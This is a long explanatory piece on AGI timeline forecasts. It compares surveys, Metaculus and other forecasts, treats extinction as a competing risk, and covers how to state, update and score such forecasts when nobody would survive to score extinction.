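The definition of AGI affects the forecast date far more than the disruption clause does. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the combined answers did not reach 50% until 2116. That is 69 years later than when they asked about tasks, even though machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job.

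### A panel that answers in two parts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happened.

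AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post describes a stricter threshold, top human performance, so anyone quoting the figures should say which definition they mean.

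The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The question does not exclude extinction, which would prevent the panel from agreeing, so the 80% is a cumulative incidence. Conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the median answer for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To get the overall chance by any date, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

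| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which happens in 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. A heading in the institute's post gives 2050 as the median without repeating the condition, so anyone who reads only the heading will put the overall median seven or eight years too early. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

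These results are only approximate, because the median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians. Suppose that three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 50% for AGI before 2100. Their chances for arrival by 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100, are 80%, 50% and 30%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the median panelist's overall chance depends on who gave which answer:

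| Panelist's chance of AGI before 2100 | First pairing: chance by 2050 | Second pairing: chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% × 30% = 28.5% | 95% × 50% = 47.5% |
| 80% | 80% × 80% = 64% | 80% × 80% = 64% |
| 50% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 50% × 30% = 15% |
| Median | 28.5% | 47.5% |

Anyone with the individual answers should calculate each panelist's overall curve first and take the median afterwards.

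The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion. AGI could exist for a year or two before half the panelists accepted that it did, which would make the forecast dates later than its arrival. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another question that asked the panel what its members would later say. A commenter on the post partly defends this approach, saying that researchers often ask about other people's views because respondents answer more honestly that way.

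The remaining 20% in the panel's answers combines prevention and later arrival, so the answers imply only that the chance of prevention coming first is at most 20%.

### Metaculus and the futures without AGI

Since 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus has collected forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the site Manifold, lists the requirements. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on sets of exam questions and programming problems. The question resolves to the date when the system is first described publicly, so an AGI that a laboratory kept secret would not count.

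In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The same forecasters expected a "weakly general" system about three years sooner, in September 2027.

The criteria that Manifold reproduces contain no rule for the case where AGI never arrives. Under Metaculus's general rule for date questions, if the event hasn't happened by the last date on the scale, the question resolves as later than that date. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than 29 March 2022 because SpaceX had not launched it by then. The scale for AGI ends in 2199, so if humanity dies out in 2050 without AGI, the correct answer is "after 2199". The forecast is therefore a cumulative incidence.

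In August 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199. That figure has to cover extinction before AGI, permanent collapse, research that never succeeds and AGI that arrives in the 23rd century. It looks low, and forecasters have little reason to get it right. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment that the best strategy on Metaculus's human extinction question is to enter the lowest probability possible, because nobody will be left to care about the score if humanity does die out.

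The same incentive applies to the AGI question. A forecaster who cares only about points can ignore every future in which no one survives to award them. The reported curve then moves from the cumulative incidence towards the probability of AGI given that nothing prevents it, though the two are close if prevention is unlikely.

Metaculus also lets users ask conditional questions, and it annuls forecasts if the condition turns out to be false. Forecasts of AGI by 2100, conditional on humans not being extinct by then, would come close to the probability given no prevention. They would also exclude futures in which AGI arrives and then kills everyone, so they would match the pension fund's figure from the previous section more closely.

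### Forecasts that assume the fastest feasible progress

Kokotajlo forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular updates on AI timelines. The project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It reserves "AGI" for a later system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

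In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns from non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed no such slowdowns. It is therefore hard to tell whether the April medians allow for them, and differences between those medians and later ones may reflect the new assumption as well as changed views.

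Because of this assumption, the simplest of the group's August models does not allow a war, ban or shortage of funds to interrupt the growth of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, to May 2028.

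Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it arrives by January 2035. The group's full model gave him 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both figures because the model seemed too confident. His adjustment accounts for flaws in the model but not for disruption, such as a treaty or a new law. If a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that such disruption would delay the Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% becomes 45%.

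On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, so the August dates may be later than the project's current forecast.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Wording that decides the type | Type | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 | Science continues without major disruption | Uninterrupted, with delays also excluded | 50% by 2047 |
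| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026, probability | Majority of the panel agrees before 2100 | Cumulative incidence | 80% before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026, year | Assumes that this happens | Conditional on arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | No arrival by 2199 counts as "after 2199" | Cumulative incidence | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (Halstead) | As fast as technically feasible | Uninterrupted, with delays also excluded | Automated Coder: 60% by January 2030 |
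| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Multiplies in the chance of avoiding derailment | Cumulative incidence | 0.4% by 2043 |

The six rows describe five different events, so an average of the last column would not be a forecast of any one of them. Adjusting the panel's 80% or the Metaculus curve for extinction would count that risk twice, unless there is reason to think the forecasters ignored the question's wording.

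### Multiplying in the chance of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are unusual in putting explicit numbers on disruption. Their forecast of 0.4% is the product of ten probabilities. Five concern technology: inventing the algorithms (60%), making AI learn faster than humans (40%), cutting the cost of running it below $25 an hour (16%), building cheap robots at scale (60%), and expanding the production of chips and power (46%). Their product is 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%), and their product is 38%.

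The paper's technical steps alone reduce the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 to about 1%. Derailment by events such as wars and pandemics then cuts it by more than half, but the paper's headline claim that the probability is less than 1% depends little on that cut.

A long product like this is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended theirs that way, but it is hard to do consistently. Someone who learned that the algorithms existed and that AI learned faster than humans would conclude that the field had done very well, and should then raise the chances of the remaining steps. If the figure for running costs rose from 16% to 50%, robots from 60% to 80%, and chips and power from 46% to 70%, the final answer would be 2.5% instead of 0.4%.

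Dependence among the derailments matters less. Several might occur in the same future, since a large war could also cause a depression. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance of avoiding all five would be 70%, and the final answer would be 0.7%. If no two ever occurred together, the chance would be 15%, and the answer would be 0.2%.

The paper also treats delays as failures. This is legitimate for a 2043 deadline, but most of the 62% chance of derailment must be delays, as noted earlier, so it can't be applied to a later date. Multiplying the expert panel's 80% chance of AGI by 2100 by the 38% chance of avoiding derailment would give 30%, and using the paper's own derailment figures for 2100 would give 58%. Neither is right, because the panel's 80% already accounts for possible wars, bans and depressions.

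### Published risks of extinction

To correct an uninterrupted forecast for extinction, the forecaster needs the chance that extinction comes before AGI, but published totals usually include extinction after AGI as well. Excluding extinction caused by AI removes most of those later cases. The remaining figure still includes extinction from plagues and wars after AGI arrives, so it is at least as large as the chance that a non-AI extinction comes first. As shown earlier, the correction cannot exceed the chance that prevention comes first, so this figure can serve as an upper limit on the correction.

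In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks of the century and tried to change each other's minds. The two groups remained far apart. These are their median probabilities of human extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
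| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 0.6% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. Adding the figures for nuclear war and engineered pathogens together gives only about 0.1% and 1.6%. The results can differ because the totals include causes that the table does not list, and because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. The larger figures are safer as an upper limit.

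The philosopher Toby Ord gave higher figures in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, including one in ten from AI. His other estimates included one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen dangers created by people, one in 50 for other dangers created by people, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimates for causes other than AI add up to about 9%.

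Ord's 9% covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction. Collapse would also prevent AGI, but tyranny might not, since a tyrant could want AGI. The 9% is therefore somewhat high as an estimate of the chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI.

None of these totals includes extinction caused by AI less capable than AGI, which would also prevent AGI from arriving. If such systems accounted for a fifth of the one-in-ten risk Ord assigns to AI, his total for events that would prevent AGI would rise from 9% to 11%.

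In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. This forecast does not belong in the correction because it concerns extinction after AGI arrives.

Ord's estimates date from 2020 and the tournament's from 2022, before AI systems could help with biology and hacking as much as they can now. A forecaster who thinks this help has made a lethal pandemic more likely should raise the figures.

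### The size of the correction

The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction without AI's involvement by 2100 at 0.6%, so the correction can lower a forecast of AGI by 2100 by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is negligible. With the experts' estimate, the limit is three points. Ord's 9% covers a full century, or about 7% between now and 2100, so the limit is about seven points.

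The actual correction is usually well below these limits, because much of the danger comes after AGI would already have arrived. The next table shows how many percentage points the correction removes from the 50% that an uninterrupted forecast reaches after a given number of years, if both hazards are constant and independent. The waits of 21 and 90 years match the survey's dates of 2047 and 2116, and the four-year wait is close to the Metaculus median.

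| Preventing events | Yearly rate | 50% after 4 years | 50% after 21 years | 50% after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ord, 9% in a century | 0.09% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Rate in earlier examples, 20% in 75 years | 0.3% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.5 |

If AGI is likely within a few years, the correction at the median date is far below one percentage point for every published risk in the table. For a median of 2047, the correction is still below one point even with Ord's figures, and it moves the median by only about three months. Earlier sections used a rate of 0.3% a year to show the mechanism clearly, which is about three times Ord's rate.

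The correction also depends on how the chance of AGI is spread over time. If nearly all of it falls just before the median date, events that would prevent AGI have more time to occur, and the figures in the table slightly more than double. With Ord's rate and a median of 2047, the correction would then be one point instead of 0.4.

If the yearly risk of an event that would prevent AGI is small and steady, the correction for a curve of any shape is approximately the product of three numbers: the chance of AGI if no such event occurs, the average wait in the futures that reach AGI, and the yearly risk. This works because a future that would reach AGI after 30 years has about 30 times the yearly risk of such an event happening first.

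Suppose the expert panelists had all forgotten about extinction and collapse, contrary to the question's wording, so that their 80% was an uninterrupted probability. Their quartiles suggest an average wait of about 27 years. At Ord's rate of 0.094% a year, the correction would be 80% × 27 × 0.094%, or two points, and the chance of AGI before 2100 would be 78%. The correction would be 0.8 points at the tournament experts' rate and less than 0.2 points at the superforecasters' rate.

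### When the correction becomes large

A slow forecast needs more correction because events that would prevent AGI have more time to occur. If a forecast that assumes no such events reaches 50% only in 2116, Ord's rate lowers that probability by 1.8 points and delays the median by about five years. A rate of 0.3% a year lowers it by 5.5 points and delays the median by about 21 years. A forecaster who expects AGI only next century, or defines it as the automation of every occupation, should therefore make the correction, even if one with a median of 2030 can reasonably skip it.

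Danger concentrated in the near future has a similar effect. If all of Ord's 9% fell in the next 20 years, the yearly rate would be 0.47%, and the correction to a 50% chance by 2047 would rise from 0.4 to about 2 percentage points.

Counting more kinds of events as preventing AGI can matter more than either. The tournament also asked about catastrophes, including those caused by AI, that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of one by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. Most such catastrophes would delay AGI without preventing it. If one in ten of the catastrophes in the experts' estimate led to permanent collapse, they would raise the chance of prevention by up to two percentage points. If all of them did, the chance of prevention would be nearly the 0.3% a year in the table's last row.

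Forecasts that exclude delays need a second adjustment, often larger than the first. The survey's forecast is 50% by 2047, and the experts' 20% risk of catastrophe works out to about 6% over the next 21 years. If every such catastrophe stopped research until after 2047, the 50% would fall by at most three points. A non-lethal delay, such as a world government halting AI development for 20 years, would lower it much further. Extinction or collapse at Ord's rate would lower Halstead's 60% for January 2030 by at most 0.2 points, while the 25% chance of a legal or political delay lowered it by 15 points.

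## Stating, revising and scoring the forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of the ambiguities in published forecasts by giving three probabilities for each date: that AGI has arrived, that an event preventing it has happened first, and that neither has happened. Readers also need to know how the forecaster defines AGI and the preventing events.

### A template for the forecast

The entries below use the invented hazards of 1% a year for arrival and 0.3% a year for prevention.

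| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Arrival | First date on which software can do any desk job as well as a typical professional, at any price, even if the public does not know |
| Preventing events | Human extinction and permanent collapse, including any caused by AI weaker than AGI |
| Delays | Wars, bans and recessions from which AI research could recover; these lower the arrival hazard |
| AGI that machines build after human extinction | Not an arrival |
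| Hazards | 1% a year for arrival and 0.3% a year for prevention, both constant |

The second part of the template gives the probabilities:

| Years from now | AGI has arrived first | A preventing event came first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4% | 2.8% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 21.3% | 6.4% | 72.3% |
| 50 | 36.8% | 11.0% | 52.2% |
| 75 | 47.9% | 14.4% | 37.7% |

Most readers need only whole numbers, such as 48%, 14% and 38% at 75 years. The decimals help with checking the sums, but hazards estimated by judgment are far less precise than that.

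The prevention column needs particular care because people are bad at expressing small risks. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its 2022 tournament, points out that members of the public gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A forecaster can guard against this by writing the hazard both ways, as 0.3% a year and as about 1 in 330 a year, and checking that both look right.

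A stacked chart shows the whole forecast, with years on the horizontal axis and probability from 0% to 100% on the vertical axis. The arrival band rises from the bottom edge and reaches 48% at year 75. The prevention band extends down from the top edge and is 14 points deep by then. The space between them is the probability that neither event has happened, which falls from 100% to 38%. Because the arrival and prevention bands each start at a flat edge, readers can measure both without subtracting.

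The bands fill the chart exactly because the three probabilities add up to 100%. Naive curves for arrival and prevention would not fit. At 75 years they give 53% for arrival and 20% for prevention, which, with the 38% for neither, add up to 111%.

A correct summary of this forecast is "There is a 48% chance that AGI will arrive within 75 years, a 14% chance that extinction or permanent collapse will rule it out first, and a 38% chance that neither will have happened." The summary "There is a 53% chance that AGI will arrive within 75 years" is wrong because it presents the uninterrupted probability as if it described the actual world. A forecaster who wants to keep the 53% can write "If nothing could rule AGI out, and research went on at the same rate, there would be a 53% chance of AGI within 75 years."

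### Means and medians when AGI may never arrive

People often state a forecast as one number, as in "I have a two-year timeline", and usually don't say which statistic it is. The median is the most likely reading, because Metaculus and the main surveys of AI researchers report medians, but some listeners will assume the mean.

An average arrival date over all futures does not exist if there is any chance, even 1%, that AGI never arrives. A future without AGI has no arrival date to include, and treating the date as infinitely far away makes the average infinite. In the running example, the chance that AGI never arrives is 23% if the hazards stay constant forever.

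The forecast has a median arrival date as long as the cumulative incidence eventually passes 50%, and the same rule applies to other percentiles. In the example, the probability of arrival reaches 25% after 30 years, 50% after 81 years and 75% after 284 years. It never reaches 80%, so there is no 80% date.

A forecaster can also take a mean or median over only the futures in which AGI arrives. These figures always exist, but they answer a different question, and they can be decades away from the overall median:

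| Summary of the same forecast | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Median over all futures | 81 |
| Median among futures in which AGI ever arrives | 53 |
| Median among futures in which AGI arrives within 75 years | 29 |
| Mean among futures in which AGI ever arrives | 77 |
| Mean over all futures | Does not exist |

A headline could therefore put AGI 29 years away or 81 years away without any change in the forecast. Arrival times calculated only from futures in which AGI arrives also get shorter when the world becomes more dangerous. If the prevention hazard rises from 0.3% to 3% a year, the median among those futures falls from 53 years to 17, because only early arrivals come before a catastrophe. The share of futures in which AGI ever arrives falls from 77% to 25%. Anyone who saw only the 17-year median would think that AI progress had sped up.

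A forecast that gives a mean or median among arrivals should therefore say in the same sentence that the figure assumes AGI arrives, and how probable that is, for example, "If AGI ever arrives, which has a 77% chance, the median date is 53 years from now."

### Revising after years in which nothing happens

Suppose ten years pass with no AGI and no preventing event. The forecaster now knows that the actual world is not one of the futures in which something happened during those years, and should remove them. After s years with neither event, the probability of arrival by the original date t becomes

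(F(t) − F(s)) / S(s)

Of the 1,000 futures in the example, 94 reached AGI in the first ten years, a preventing event came first in 28, and 878 remain. AGI arrives by year 75 in 479 of the original futures, so it arrives by then in 385 of the remaining ones. The probability of AGI by year 75 is now 385/878, or 43.9%, down from 47.9%. The same rule with G in place of F gives a 13% probability of prevention, which leaves 43% for neither.

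When a patient's record stops early, Alberge and colleagues use this expression to divide the patient's remaining probability among the events that could still happen.

The probability falls from 47.9% to 43.9% because only 65 of the 75 years are left, not because the forecaster has become more pessimistic about AI. The probability of AGI within the *next* 75 years is still 47.9%, and the median is still 81 years away, because both hazards are constant. Constant hazards imply that the median date moves one year later every year, though this may make the forecaster look evasive.

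A common mistake is to divide by 1 − F(s), the share of futures without AGI by time s, instead of S(s). This gives 42.5%, which is too low because 1 − F(s) includes futures in which humanity died out during the ten years.

When the forecaster is unsure of the hazards, quiet years also change which hazards are plausible. In the earlier example with equal weight on a fast and a slow scenario (arrival hazards of 10% and 0.5% a year), AGI had a 62.6% chance of arriving within 75 years, and the fast share of event-free futures fell to 28% after ten years. The forecaster should revise the weights to match:

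| After ten quiet years | Weight on fast scenario | AGI by the original date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 50% | 61.2% |
| Weights revised | 28% | 45.3% |

The new weight on each scenario is proportional to its old weight times its event-free probability at year ten. A forecaster who applies the revision formula to the averaged F and S curves gets 45.3% without having to update the weights separately. The mistake comes from averaging the separate scenarios with the old weights.

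After ten quiet years, the median changes even more, from 24 to 99 years after the original date. Most of the weight is then on the slow scenario, so the curve passes 50% only when slow futures have had a long time to reach AGI. A reader who followed only the median would think the forecaster had abandoned the earlier view, but the new median follows from that view.

Survival is also evidence about the prevention hazard, but people dispute how to use it because nobody could have observed the alternative. For small hazards, the dispute hardly matters over a decade. If a forecaster is evenly split between prevention hazards of 0.1% and 0.5% a year, updating on ten years of survival shifts the weights only to 51–49 in favor of the lower hazard.

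All of this assumes that the forecaster has learned nothing else. In practice, ten years would also bring new AI systems, wars and treaties. The forecaster should change the hazards in response and recalculate the curve.

### Scoring three outcomes

A score should reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse one. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) lists the Brier score as a common example.

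For a forecast with three outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of three squared errors. The outcome that happened counts as 1 and the other two count as 0. A perfect forecast scores zero, and the worst possible score is two. A report of 48%, 14% and 38% scores

(0.48 − 1)² + (0.14 − 0)² + (0.38 − 0)² = 0.43

if AGI arrives first. It scores 0.63 if neither event has happened by the date, and 1.11 if a preventing event came first.

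If the reported probabilities are right, the average score is 0.606. A forecaster who believes them but instead reports 53%, 14% and 33%, using the naive figure for arrival and assigning the remainder to "neither", can expect 0.611. The naive report is worse on average, but the difference is so small that one outcome is almost no evidence of which report is better. It would take about 1,400 independent forecasts of this kind for the difference to reach two standard errors.

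Scoring the earlier dates in the template gives a result sooner but mostly tests the arrival hazard. At ten years, the correct probability of arrival is 9.4% and the naive one is 9.5%, so early scores can't show whether the forecaster accounted correctly for events that would prevent arrival.

The way a platform averages Brier scores over time can also distort them. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this problem on Good Judgment Open and related sites, which averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question was open. The first few days made up the whole score if the event happened early, but only a small part of it if the event never happened.

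In one of their examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. A forecaster who believes the 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. A question about AGI has the same structure, since it resolves "yes" as soon as AGI arrives but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. With the example's hazards, a 75-year deadline and one forecast a year, the best report in the first year would be about 86%, even if someone were always there to record the result. Dividing the total score by the question's planned length, instead of the time it stayed open, removes the incentive to exaggerate.

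Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern consistent with this in forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The forecasts started too high, though Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters did this deliberately. Prizes for the top few places can also distort reports. In their simulations of a five-question tournament with 30 other players, a perfectly informed forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest reports and 17.3% with distorted ones.

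### Calibration under competing risks

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. With competing events, this must hold for each kind of event at every date, which makes calibration harder to check. Alberge and colleagues propose two measures of it.

One measure compares a model's average predicted curve with the Aalen–Johansen curve, as described earlier, and combines the gaps between them over all dates and all kinds of event.

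The other uses the timing of events. For each case in which an event happened, the analyst takes the predicted probability that it would happen by that date and divides it by the predicted probability that it would ever happen. If the predictions are calibrated, these ratios are spread evenly between zero and one. In the running example, an arrival at year 53 has a ratio of 0.5. If a forecaster used the same method on 100 past technologies and 80 of those that arrived had ratios below 0.5, the method would be predicting arrivals too late.

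Measures designed for a single kind of event can give the wrong result. Alberge and colleagues used one to test the Aalen–Johansen estimator on data from breast cancer patients. The estimator passed for deaths from breast cancer but usually failed for other deaths, even though it is reliable for both in large samples.

They also found that most of the models they tested were worst calibrated for the rarest event. AGI forecasts may have the same problem with the events that would prevent AGI, which are rare and matter most. Shifting each model's curves by the measured gap improved its Brier score, averaged over time, without changing how it ranked patients by risk.

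Correct ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Da Silva and Alvares refitted a published model of hard-drive failure that reportedly ranked pairs of drives correctly 95.8% of the time. The observed risk of failure within 36 months was 2.1 percentage points above the refitted model's average prediction. Similarly, a forecaster might correctly judge that AGI will come before fusion power and still give badly wrong probabilities for both.

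The comparison curve also has to account for events that prevent AGI. If an evaluator treats those events as censoring, the curve is itself naive, so a naive forecast will match it and appear calibrated.

None of this can calibrate a forecast of AGI directly, because AGI arrives at most once. The timing measure also needs records long enough for most of the possible events to have happened, and the curve comparison needs many cases. A forecaster can test a method on a complete list of past technologies, or check their own record on questions that resolve sooner. Either test is useful, but neither shows that the skill carries over to a 75-year forecast of something unprecedented.

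### Nobody collects a score after extinction

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if someone applies it to every outcome. As the Metaculus questions showed, a forecaster who cares only about points can ignore the possibility of extinction, which distorts the forecast by a calculable amount.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out the general result. If evaluators multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the true probability of each outcome times its weight, rescaled so that the total is 100%. Here the weight is zero for prevention and one for the other two outcomes. The best report of arrival is then

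47.9% / (47.9% + 37.7%) = 56%

This is the probability given no prevention. The best report for prevention is 0%, and the remaining 44% goes to neither. The average Brier scores show the conflict, with lower scores being better:

| Report for arrival, prevention and neither | Scored in every future | Scored only by survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, 14%, 38% (honest) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 56%, 0%, 44% | 0.64 | 0.49 |

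Lerch and colleagues worried about the opposite selection, in which the public judges forecasters only after a disaster. They simulated a forecaster whose predictions were always far too high. Over all outcomes, this forecaster's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for an ideal forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster's error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. Judging forecasters only after disasters therefore rewards those who always predict one. Extinction forecasts have the reverse problem, because they can be judged only if extinction hasn't happened, which rewards forecasters who never predict it.

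The incentive also affects markets. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* argues that anyone could buy "No" on human extinction and never lose, which is probably a large part of why the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi have no markets on it. The bias can spread to other questions, since traders have reason to price every long-term event as if humanity will survive to settle the bet.

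The Metaculus question *human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) closes in January 2100, and its forecast stood at 1% in October 2025. We can't tell from this figure whether the incentive lowered it. Many forecasters answer honestly out of pride or concern, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave 1%. But Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* notes that those superforecasters faced the same problem, although the organisers tried to control for it.

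Forecasters may care less about an outcome that would be scored late, and extinction is an extreme case of this problem. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. A "yes" would soon bring him many points, while a "no" would come so late that he probably wouldn't care. For a question that closes in 2100, most of today's forecasters will be dead by the time a "no" is scored, even if civilisation is thriving.

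### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for the forecaster to give two probabilities, one that survivors can score and one that they can't. The first is the probability of AGI given no prevention, 56%, and the second is the probability that prevention comes first, 14.4%. Multiplying 56% by 85.6%, the probability that prevention doesn't come first, gives the cumulative incidence of 47.9%. Survivors can score the 56% fairly because it concerns only futures in which there are survivors.

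The conditional likelihood score, one of those that Lerch and colleagues describe, automatically rescales a report to the outcomes that evaluators can see, then scores it. The honest report and the one that puts prevention at 0% both become 56% for arrival and 44% for neither, so they get the same score. The forecaster no longer gains by denying the risk of extinction, but doesn't gain by estimating it well either. A second version also rewards a good estimate of the outcomes outside the range, but it requires someone to record that one of them happened.

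Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of forecasters will say instead of for predicting the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no accuracy-based reward. Answers under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those given without an accuracy-based reward. They were slightly less accurate than those under proper scoring, but that difference was not significant. However, the experiment had to use questions with known answers, and the review expresses doubt that its design fully tested the method. A second study applied the method to outcomes that nobody could observe, so it could show how the method works in practice but not whether the answers were right.

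Reciprocal scoring also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If each forecaster expects the others to report the naive 53%, each scores best by predicting 53%.

The 2022 tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts for a similar reason. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave much lower risks of extinction by 2100:

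| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that people who can predict others' views probably understand the opposing arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower figures. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone whose estimate is far from the typical one will predict the others badly, whether or not that estimate is right. Since the typical estimates were low, the worst predictors would then tend to be people with high estimates. The table fits both explanations.

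Markets could instead trade something that pays off before everyone is dead. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested tickets to refuges, which would rise in price as people worried more about a disaster. *futarchy xrisks and near misses* accepts that this might let traders collect their winnings, but objects that those who bet on a disaster still profit only if it happens. At a hazard of 0.3% a year, they would wait more than 300 years on average. Few traders would tie up money for that long, so the price might reflect their impatience more than the risk.

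In another approach, a panel of experts in 2100 would resolve the Manifold market *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* by judging how likely survival had been on 1 January 2024. The panel could conclude that humanity had been lucky, so a forecaster who gave a high risk could still win. But the result would depend on the panel's opinion, and forecasters would have to wait about 75 years for it.

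Questions about disasters that leave survivors avoid the problem more directly, because people would be left to score them. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, when their forecast for extinction was 1%. A good record on such questions would be evidence of a forecaster's judgement about large disasters, but not about how likely a large disaster is to lead to extinction.

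Nobody yet has a way to reward an accurate estimate of the chance that extinction comes before AGI. Forecasters should report this estimate separately and show how they got it, so that readers can judge the reasoning.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Is the definition of AGI precise enough to give arrival a date? Check whether it depends on price, public knowledge or widespread use.
2. Which events count as preventing AGI? Wars, bans and collapses that end in recovery belong in the arrival hazard.
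3. Does the prevention figure leave out catastrophes that follow AGI? Published totals for extinction usually include them.
4. Do the probabilities of arrival first, prevention first and neither add up to 100% at each date? Make sure that the forecaster calculated "neither" separately and didn't just use whatever was left.
5. Does the question assume that nothing goes wrong? If it does, the answer is an uninterrupted probability and may exclude delays as well.
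6. Does the probability of arrival fall when the forecaster raises the prevention hazard to 50% a year and leaves the arrival hazard alone? If not, the curve is naive.
7. Is the correction large enough to matter? Espuny-Pujol recommends checking the combined excess of the naive curves first, because no single curve's excess can be larger. In the example it is 53% times 20%, or about 11 points, so the correction deserves attention.
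8. Did the forecaster average the curves from different scenarios, or only their hazards? Averaging the hazards can cause a much larger error than ignoring extinction.
9. Which futures does each mean or median cover? If it covers only those in which AGI arrives, look for the probability that AGI arrives at all.
10. If time has passed since the first version, did the forecaster divide by the event-free probability and reweight the scenarios?
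11. Who will score the forecast, and when? If only survivors can, treat the prevention figure as a judgement that no score has tested.
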